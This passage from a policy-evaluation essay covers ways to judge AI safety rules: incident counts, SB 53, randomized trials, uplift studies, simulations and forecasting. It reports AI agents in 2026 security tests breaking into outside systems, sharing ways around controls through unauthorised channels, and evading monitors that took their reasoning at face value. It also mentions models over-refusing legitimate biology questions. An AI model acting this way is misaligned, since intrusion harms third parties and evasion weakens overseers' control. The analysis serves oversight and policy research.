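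The table also has far fewer precursors below one in 10,000 than just above it, even though small mishaps normally outnumber large ones. The most likely explanation is that analysts missed many of the smallest precursors or never scored them, so even this record probably undercounts them.

### Does AI have an accident sequence?

The nuclear method needs a list of the steps from the first failure to the harm, and a probability for each step. Nuclear engineers have both, because they know how a reactor works and have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail.

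For most AI catastrophes, nobody has established either the sequence of failures that would lead to one or the probability of each step. Hacking by AI models comes closest. A plausible sequence is that a model tries to leave its test environment, the barriers fail, an outside system is open to attack, nobody notices in time, and the damage spreads. The probabilities are harder to establish. Anthropic roughly estimated one of them in September 2026, after its Claude models had entered real outside systems. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The company warns that the simulation may be a poor guide to real behaviour. Even an accurate figure would soon be out of date, because behaviour changes more from one AI model to the next than failure rates do between generator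 models.

The steps also aren't independent. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) shared their ways around the controls, so once one agent had beaten a safeguard, others could too. Multiplying the probabilities, as in the generator example, would therefore understate the danger.

One careful analyst could easily put the chance that the Hugging Face break-in would become a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and another at one in 100,000, and nobody could show which was right. For now, evaluators would do better to record which safeguards failed, which held and what finally stopped the event. They can't calculate the risk of catastrophe from such a record, but they can see whether the same safeguard keeps failing.

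### The break-outs of 2026

Between July and September 2026, at least seven incidents became public in which AI models took unauthorised actions on real outside systems during security tests.

| Who disclosed it | Date in 2026 | What happened | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Models left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, among others | The models' actions were misaligned with their tasks |
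| Anthropic | 30 July | In three incidents, Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | At first, mainly an operational failure; by September, misalignment |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in the institute's own test | Anthropic began a separate analysis |
| Anthropic | September | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January | Provisionally, no worse than the first three |

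Meta also said its models had hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the institute's case, which differs from the others because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot". OpenAI had already had smaller warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

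A nuclear regulator would probably have treated the warnings as possible precursors and analysed them. At OpenAI, the people who led the response to a security problem in early July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. A shared file of near misses might have brought the two observations together, but someone would still have had to recognise what they meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings of May and June.

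Anthropic changed its explanation of its own three cases within weeks. In July it reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued its tasks recklessly, although it had not tried to hide what it did. A database that sorted incidents by cause would have had to move all three from "human error" to "model behaviour", even though no new incident had occurred.

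### Why California's law did not cover the first case

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, lists four kinds of incident:

- access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, without permission, if this leads to death or injury;
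- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth might apply. It excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so that exception probably would not have helped the company. The agents did communicate through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, but it is open to interpretation whether they deceived anybody or only got past a barrier, and how much risk this added.

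At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the case "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considers the answer "far from clear". New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours does not narrow this gap.

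The nuclear rules show what a broader duty looks like.

| | SB 53 | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| What operators must report | Mostly incidents that have already hurt people or done enormous damage | Also many equipment failures and unsafe conditions that hurt nobody |
| Usual deadline for a written report | 15 days after discovery | 60 days after discovery |
| What officials do with it | Review it | Screen it, then estimate the probability of core damage where needed |
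| What the public can see | A yearly summary with anonymised totals, from 2027 | Event reports, and a searchable database of every precursor |

California's deadline is shorter, but that matters little if an event is not reportable. If the yearly summary lists no incidents for 2026, readers will not be able to tell whether the year was safe or the definition was narrow, and 2026 was clearly not free of trouble. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, by contrast, links to a database where anyone can look up individual precursors by year.

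The amendment OpenAI requested defines incidents by the threat to another organisation's systems, although Constantin reports that the company also wanted stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls. The definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but probably not the May and June warnings, which concerned OpenAI's own network. It would therefore add some near misses to the record but leave out the earlier ones, which give the most time to act.

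A wider definition would bring officials many reports that lead to no further action. The NRC's staff screened out 85% of the reports it received in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make, and predicts that serious incidents will become more frequent as models improve.

### More reports, fewer incidents

Suppose that developers report 10 incidents in one year and 30 the next. Newspapers would say that AI had become three times as dangerous. But suppose also that developers detected 10% of incidents in the first year and 50% in the second, because they had started reading their models' logs. Dividing the reports by the share detected gives

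- first year: 10 / 0.10 = 100 incidents;
- second year: 30 / 0.50 = 60 incidents.

The true number fell by 40% while the reports tripled. But this conclusion depends heavily on the detection rate. If developers had detected 30% in the second year instead of 50%, the same number of reports would mean that the true number had stayed at 100.

Something similar happened in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company searched its old test records because of OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest of the three incidents it found dated from April. Plotted by date of disclosure, the cases look like a sudden outbreak in July, although they go back at least to January.

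Victims can't be relied on to report incidents, because they may not notice them. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. But by the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that Claude had entered, and neither had noticed anything. A register that relied on victims would have included the Hugging Face case but missed these two.

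A law can also change the detection rate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that OpenAI's proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing. If California adopted the proposal and the monitoring worked, reported incidents would probably rise at first, and an evaluator who relied on the raw count would judge the law a failure. Penalties could have the opposite effect if developers expected that looking for incidents would only get them into trouble.

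Timing also makes incident counts hard to interpret. Alarm over the summer's incidents led Governor Newsom to order new safety rules in September, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Incidents may become rarer even if the new rules have no effect, as with the automated calls before New Hampshire's primary, but reports may still rise if developers keep searching harder.

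### Why seven incidents are not enough

Even if every incident is detected, small counts vary by chance. A developer with four incidents one year and two the next may have become safer or may have been lucky.

Suppose a policy halves the rate of incidents, and an evaluator compares equal periods before and after it. If nothing had changed, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either period. With the rate halved, two thirds fall in the first period and one third in the second. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. The standard multipliers for these are 0.84 and 1.96, and the total number of incidents needed is about

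[(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3)) / (1/2 − 1/3)]² ≈ 68.

To detect that a policy had halved the rate of incidents, an evaluator would need about 70 incidents in total, with about 47 before the policy and 23 after it. If there were seven incidents a year before the policy, that would take almost seven years of records on each side, and the models would have changed greatly by then. Detecting the effect of a policy that prevented 90% of incidents would take only about nine incidents in total, but for one that prevented a quarter it would take about 380.

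The formula works only for independent events, so counting every agent separately would not help. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, but they were passing information to one another, so they are much closer to one event than to 700. Likewise, four of the seven test runs in Anthropic's four incidents attacked the same target.

Near misses are more useful. If they are ten times as common as break-ins and a policy reduces both in the same proportion, eight months of records on each side of the policy's start would be enough, instead of almost seven years. The assumption that both fall in the same proportion needs checking, because a policy could easily eliminate the simplest escapes and leave the most dangerous ones.

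### Making the counts comparable

A usable definition must include events that harmed nobody. For AI tests, it could start with any case in which a model reached a system it was not allowed to use, classified by whether the model stayed inside the developer's network, reached the internet, or got into somebody else's computers. If legislators later widen the definition, the state should keep publishing the old count beside the new one for a few years. It should also specify whether it is counting incidents, victims or test runs.

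The count then has to be divided by the number of chances for an incident to occur. For nuclear power, the number of reactors is public. The United States had 94 in operation in 2024, so the year's 165 event reports come to about 1.8 per reactor. AI developers seldom publish an equivalent figure, but Anthropic did. It found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, found four incidents, or about one in 120 million.

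Both figures are correct, but the second makes Claude look about 2,500 times safer. The first is better for judging hacking tests because it includes only runs with some chance of a break-out. Ideally the denominator would also reflect how long each run lasted, since a model has fewer chances to break out in a short test. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of work.

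It is hard to estimate what share of incidents has been detected, but two separate searches of the same records can help. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents. That puts the total at about 15 / 0.5 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

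Anthropic's searches amount to a rough version of this check. The first found three incidents and missed a fourth, which came to light in August while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The wider search found all four and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four cases are very few, and both searches used AI to read the transcripts, so they may have missed the same things. Anthropic also tested some of its new monitors on the three main incidents. They would have missed the one that worried the company most, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated.

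Developers could also plant fake incidents in their logs and see how many their monitors catch. A monitor that catches 40 out of 50 has a detection rate of about 80% for incidents of that kind. An evaluator who repeated the test every year with the same mix of easy and hard cases could adjust the incident count for improvements in monitoring. The test would still miss new kinds of misbehaviour, since nobody would know to plant them.

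### The year 2000 problem

Sometimes people agree that the count is close to zero but disagree about what it means. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so a computer might treat 1 January 2000 as a day in 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* estimates that governments and companies spent about $300 billion on preparations. *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*, a comparison of the United States and Russia, puts the cost at about $500 billion. Only minor problems occurred on the day.

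People who had done the repairs took this as proof that the repairs had worked. Others concluded that the danger had been invented, perhaps to enrich programmers. Both sides would have expected a quiet day, so it could not settle the argument.

Comparisons between countries looked more promising. Russia, South Korea, Italy and Spain had reputations for preparing much less than the United States or Britain, yet they came through almost as well. Taken at face value, this suggests that most of the spending was useless. The result troubled even people who had run the preparations. "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," said Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international group on the problem, in a press report that the Cult Education Institute reproduced as *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

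However, the countries differed in more than their preparations. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000), which defends the spending, argues that Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping with failures. Late starters could also use corrected software that suppliers had developed for earlier customers. American repairs may therefore have protected Italian companies, and if so, comparing the two countries understates how useful the repairs were. Banks and telephone companies may also have prepared extensively in countries whose governments did little.

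Audits of 100,000 personal computers in Britain in 1998 also found that a quarter could not handle the change of date. The fault was therefore not a hoax, but the audits don't show how much harm it would have done, since many of those machines would only have printed the wrong year on a letter.

Most likely, the fault was real and the repairs prevented many failures, but experts overestimated the damage in places that did little to fix it. Their forecasts for the least prepared countries were the best test of their views, and they were too pessimistic. This is some evidence that they also exaggerated the damage the United States would have suffered without repairs, but it is weaker evidence than the sceptics suppose, because American companies relied more on old software.

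A comparison of similar companies within one country would have been more informative. Suppose that in January 2000, two of 100 Italian manufacturers that had repaired their systems suffered a serious failure, compared with twelve of 100 that had not. The repairs would appear to have prevented ten failures per hundred companies, even though Italy as a whole had few failures that month. But the manufacturers that skipped the repairs may have been the ones that hardly used computers, in which case ten per hundred would underestimate how many failures the repairs prevented at the companies that made them.

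## Experiments and simulations: testing one link at a time

If somebody had drawn lots to decide which Italian manufacturers repaired their systems before 2000, the two groups would have depended on computers to about the same degree, and a difference in failures between them would have measured the effect of the repairs. Randomised trials use chance in this way to decide who gets the treatment, so the groups differ in other respects only by luck, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck could produce.

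Nobody can run such a trial on AI catastrophes. Suppose again that the yearly risk is 2% without a policy and 1% with it. Researchers would need about 2,300 country-years with the policy and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Collecting that much data from a hundred countries would take 46 years. The countries would also have to be isolated from one another, because an epidemic or a runaway model in one would harm the rest.

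Researchers can still run randomised experiments on the smaller steps by which a rule might reduce harm. They can test whether inspections make workplaces safer, whether auditors tell the truth, and whether a safeguard stops a novice from learning something dangerous.

### Safety inspections by lottery

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so comparing inspected workplaces with the rest is misleading. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), such comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment. The same problem arises with any rule introduced in response to danger.

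California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in high-injury industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales or the firms' survival.

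A US Department of Labor review, published under the same title, rated this causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers knew which firms the agency had drawn but did not have the list it drew from, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. Some of the comparison firms may have been on the agency's list and escaped a visit because inspectors had some discretion. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which is reassuring.

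The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by a real lottery and kept the list of those chosen. According to Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, the study covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Over four years, being chosen for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were visited, so the effect of an inspection was about 3% / 0.8, or 4%. The p-value was 0.07, so if inspections did nothing, luck alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

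The federal result is probably the better guide, because the lottery created the comparison group and the sample was much larger. But the two programmes differed, and the researchers counted different injuries. A 4% effect can still be good value, since an inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, which works out at roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. No manager would notice an effect that small at one factory, and even a sample of 13,251 workplaces was barely large enough to detect it.

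An AI regulator that can't inspect everyone could copy the method cheaply by choosing some of its targets at random and keeping the full list it drew from. But it should not expect the same effect. Workplace inspectors look for familiar hazards, such as an unguarded blade, and workplace injuries are common enough to count.

There are also too few frontier developers for a randomized trial. Six companies signed the White House accord. If a regulator inspected three of them at random and all three then did better than the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in twenty. Random selection would be more informative among the thousands of businesses that use AI in hiring or medicine. Within a single developer, a regulator could choose safety tests at random and repeat them without warning.

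### Who pays the auditor

Under the accord, AI companies hire their own outside auditors, as heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to do since 1996. In Gujarat, auditors could lose their licence for false reports, and a factory could not keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

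With the state regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. Half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- each factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings;
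- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit, and suspiciously many were just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings typically vary. The dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

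Few experiments follow a rule through so many steps, from how auditors are paid to whether they report truthfully to whether factories pollute less. The result is a strong reason to distrust an audit when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. It applies to the accord's auditors, and less directly to the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have invited in. A government could instead charge developers a levy, assign the auditors and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests. Copying only one of these measures would be risky, because Duflo and colleagues tested their four changes as a package and can't say which mattered.

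AI audits would also be harder to check by repeating the tests. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. But two honest teams that test a model's hacking ability with different prompts may get quite different results, so paying auditors according to how well their results agree could penalize the more inventive team. Repeat checks would suit simpler claims, such as that a test took place, that a safeguard was on, or that the published score matches the log.

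Penalties matter too. Gujarat's regulator can close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, whereas the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. More truthful reports may not change much at a large AI company if the penalty for a bad one is that small.

### Does AI help novices do dangerous work?

Much AI regulation assumes that a model could enable an untrained person to do something dangerous, such as making a virus. Researchers can test this by giving some novices AI and others only the internet. They call the difference in performance "uplift".

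*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The research group Active Site organised the trial in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the participants' samples did not know who had used AI.

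| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

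The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from AI, but it provides little evidence for or against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

AI helped much more with biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the study was small. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another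 47 did the programming tasks.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two results and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. One explanation is that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another in the Active Site participants' chats and notebooks. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached a planning step that required no manual skill, 31 got it wrong, often after bad advice from a model. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

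Trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. METR (2026) reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running a new trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run before each release are still a good guide. Some newer trials are larger. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one with 527 teams that compared access to an unreleased model with access to the internet across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks.

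Researchers have also begun to agree on rules for such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines on matters such as whether a test measures the right ability, who its result applies to and whether others can check it. Several address problems specific to AI, such as people in the comparison group secretly using a chatbot or a developer updating the model halfway through. Both happened to some degree in the Active Site trial. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, though leaving them out changed no conclusion, and the AI group gained access to GPT-5 in the seventh week.

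Under the guidelines, researchers should also have a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before they claim a new causal effect. This would prevent many false alarms, but a trial would need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. The stricter standard makes sense for scientific claims. But a regulator deciding whether a model needs a safeguard should probably act on weaker evidence, because a missed danger could do far more harm than an unnecessary filter.

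### What a required safeguard removes

Since the Active Site models had their filters off, the trial measured the help that an unprotected model gives. A trial of a safeguard needs three groups. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 30% with an unprotected model and 15% with a protected one. The model's uplift is 20 percentage points without the safeguard and 5 with it, so the safeguard removes

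1 − 5/20 = 75% of the uplift.

METR notes that adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once researchers have recruited the participants. But distinguishing a 30% rate from a 15% rate takes about 120 people per group, or 360 across three groups, more than twice the size of the Active Site trial. The method also works only if the unprotected model provides uplift. Otherwise the safeguard has nothing to remove, and a regulator could wrongly conclude that the safeguard would be useless on the next model too.

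Participants must also want to get past the safeguard, as an attacker would. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A good trial would pay people for succeeding and give them several models, because someone refused by one model can ask another. To measure what a law adds, researchers should compare the safeguard it requires with the one the developer would have used anyway.

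Counting how often a model refuses is much cheaper, but it can lead researchers to credit the wrong safeguard. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, added filters to biology assistants and tested whether the combined system blocked risky questions more often than harmless ones. Two of the six combinations passed, both using the same Claude model, whose provider already blocked risky questions 55.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones. One added filter made no difference to that gap, and the other narrowed it by 4.3 points. A law requiring such a filter would have looked effective even though the provider's own blocking produced the entire gap.

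Claude Opus 4.8 also refused about a third of a separate set of legitimate biology questions. A refusal rate does not measure how much dangerous information remains when a filter removes only part of an answer. Mahato tried to measure this with other AI models, but none was reliable enough, so Mahato does not claim that the filters reduce biological risk.

### Policies tried out on simulated people

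A trial can't easily show how companies, voters and foreign governments would respond to a law that doesn't exist yet. Several research groups have used language models to simulate such responses. Three varied examples from 2026 are *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues), *PolicySim*, and *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues).

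| Study | What the models simulated | What the researchers measured | What they checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Stories about AI harms, rewritten as if certain policies were in force | How much less severe and widespread the harm seemed | Ratings by members of the public |
| *PolicySim* | Social media users and interventions by the platform | What users posted, how they behaved and how opinions shifted | Real Twitter posts and behaviour |
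| Le and colleagues | Governments, companies and others responding to AI policies | Whether a policy passed, whom it affected and whether it helped or hurt them | Public records of what happened |

Barnett and colleagues say that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. Their model's ratings matched people's fairly well, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.79. But both the people and the model were rating stories that a language model had generated, including how well the policy worked. The method can't reveal that a real policy would fail for a reason missing from those stories. It is better suited to narrowing down the options, since 31 possible measures against political manipulation can be combined in over two billion ways.

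*PolicySim* comes closer to real behaviour, because researchers can compare its simulated users with actual ones. But a model that imitates people's ordinary habits well may still mispredict how they would react to a new rule.

Le and colleagues set the hardest test. They had a model predict whether a policy would pass and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of adopted and failed policies it predicted correctly. The model scored 0.80 from the text alone and 0.89 when it was also given earlier events. But a guess based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86, so the model added little. Simulating each affected party separately did not help either. At predicting who would gain or lose, a single model that considered all the parties together scored 0.77 out of 1, while separate simulated parties that exchanged messages over three rounds scored 0.70.

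None of the three studies checked whether a policy reduced real harm. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) observes that most such simulations are not calibrated against real-world data. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulations should not inform consequential decisions without clear limits on how people build, validate and use them. That seems right when the aim is to estimate the size of a policy's effect, but the risk is smaller if officials use a simulation only to find objections they had overlooked.

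### The probability that the policy prevented the harm

In a simulation, unlike in the real world, researchers can run the same situation with and without a policy. In *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) show how to use the two results to judge the policy's contribution to an outcome, using a method that climate scientists apply to extreme weather.

Let p0 be the chance of harm in some period without the policy, and p1 the chance with it. If the policy was in force and the period was quiet, the probability that the quiet is owed to the policy is

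(p0 − p1) / (1 − p1).

An example from Goyal and colleagues shows why. Suppose 30% of online discussions turn into severe harassment, but only 8% do if a program replies to the first rude message. Out of 100 discussions with the program, 92 avoid severe harassment. Seventy would have avoided it anyway, so the program prevented it in the other 22, or about 24% of the 92.

For an AI policy that cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the formula gives

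- for one quiet year: (0.02 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1%;
- for ten quiet years: (0.183 − 0.096) / (1 − 0.096) ≈ 10%.

The ten-year result matches the earlier count of quiet decades; 0.183 and 0.096 are the chances of at least one catastrophe in ten years.

A policy with these low percentages can still be effective. Goyal and colleagues also calculate the chance that the policy would have prevented a harm that occurred without it. This chance is 1 − p1/p0, which is 50% here, even though the policy is responsible for only one quiet year in a hundred. An inquiry into a catastrophe that occurred without the policy should use the 50%, and a minister claiming credit for a quiet year under the policy should use the 1%.

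The formula assumes that the policy never causes the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose that without the policy there would be two catastrophes in 100 years, and that the policy prevents 1.5 of them on average but causes another 0.5. The yearly risk still falls from 2% to 1%, but the policy is now responsible for about 1.5% of the quiet years instead of 1%, and for half of the catastrophes that still occur. When the assumption fails, the formula therefore gives only a minimum for the share of quiet years due to the policy, and it doesn't show how many catastrophes the policy causes.

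It also assumes that the policy's adoption is unrelated to other causes of the harm, which is wrong if a government acts because a danger is growing. Suppose the risk is 2% a year in calm times, when there is no policy. In dangerous times it would be 4%, but a policy halves it to 2%. Somebody who compares the two observed rates will find no difference and give the policy no credit. The policy should get credit for (0.04 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 2%, of the quiet years.

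Random assignment satisfies this second assumption. A simulation does too, but only within the simulated world. Goyal and colleagues stress that a simulation's result applies to the real world only if the simulated p0 and p1 are close to the real ones. Researchers can check this for online harassment, which happens every day, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The 10% figure applies only if the policy works. Ten years without a catastrophe raise an undecided observer's confidence that it works to only about 53%. If the alternative is that the policy does nothing, the chance that it prevented a catastrophe in that decade is 0.53 × 0.10, or about 5%.

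Trials can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Suppose that a quarter of the 2% yearly risk comes from people who could succeed only with AI's help, and that a required safeguard stops three quarters of them. The yearly risk falls to 2% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.6%, and if ten years pass without an attack, the chance that the safeguard prevented one is about 4%. A three-group trial could estimate the share of these people the safeguard stops, but no trial can estimate how much of the risk comes from them, because that depends on how many people would attempt such an attack and what they could already do without AI.

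## Forecasts and evaluation plans made before a law takes effect

When no trial can supply a number that officials need, they have to rely on an estimate. An estimate made before a law takes effect has one advantage over a later one, because the forecaster does not yet know how things turned out. For a proposed law, an official could ask for two conditional forecasts, one of the chance of harm if the law passes and one of the chance if it does not. The difference between them is not necessarily the law's effect.

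### Two correct forecasts and a wrong conclusion

Suppose a legislature is considering an AI safety law, and the danger is equally likely to look low or high when it votes. The law would halve the risk in either case, but legislators are much more likely to pass it if the danger looks high.

| | Danger looks low | Danger looks high |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of serious harm without the law | 2% | 10% |
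| Chance of serious harm with the law | 1% | 5% |

A forecaster who knows all of this will correctly give these answers:

- if the law passes: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%;
- if it does not pass: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

The law would lower the average risk from 6% to 3%, but the forecasts make it appear to raise the risk by 0.6 percentage points. They are misleading because the law's passage is also evidence that the danger looked high.

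The blogger Dynomight gives a military example in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*. Suppose people bet on the chance of nuclear war if President Trump imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They will consider the risk that American and Russian forces fight each other, but also that a president who orders a no-fly zone is in a bold mood and may do other dangerous things. The betting odds will therefore reflect his mood as well as the effect of the zone. Anders_H described the general problem in a 2015 blog post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with an example in which a society that follows such forecasts makes the wrong decision.

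Futarchy is a proposal to let betting markets of this kind choose policies. Its inventor, the economist Robin Hanson, thinks the problem is manageable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recommends letting people with inside information about the decision trade too, and announcing the time of the decision just before it happens. The price should then already reflect any information the decision would have revealed. Dynomight doubts that this is enough, and argues that no rule for paying out the bets can make traders always bid what they believe.

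Hanson's remedies suit a company board better than a legislature, since a market price could never reflect every legislator's private reasons. A simpler precaution is to specify the level of danger in the question. In the example, a forecaster told to assume that the danger looked high would answer 5% with the law and 10% without it, which shows that the law halves the risk. This works only if the official can define "looks high" by something observable before the vote, such as a model reaching a developer's own threshold for hacking ability.

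### The forecast that nobody can score

Forecasters earn trust by having their forecasts scored against what happens. A common method, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. Someone who forecast a 4% chance of harm if a law passed would score 0.04², or 0.0016, if the law passed and no harm followed.

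The same person's forecast for the world without the law cannot be scored, whether it was 6% or 60%, because that world never occurred. A forecaster who expects the law to pass, and wants it to, can therefore exaggerate the danger of rejecting it without hurting their score.

Making the decision partly at random can solve this problem in principle. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) summarises formal results showing that a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every option only if the decision-maker might pick any of them at random. Suppose a state used a random draw that gave a law a 95% chance of adoption. Whenever the draw went against the law, the state would multiply the score of the "no law" forecast by 1/0.05, or 20, to make up for how rarely anyone could check it. Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that decision-makers lose less by sometimes dropping a planned change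 at random than by sometimes making an unplanned one.

A legislature is unlikely to choose at random whether to drop a law against catastrophes, though an agency might do so with minor rules. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes an alternative in which forecasters predict an observable proxy for the consequences of each option. Officials can then score every forecaster without leaving the decision to chance. But the forecasts are only as useful as the proxy, and there is no agreed proxy for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

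### How good the forecasters are

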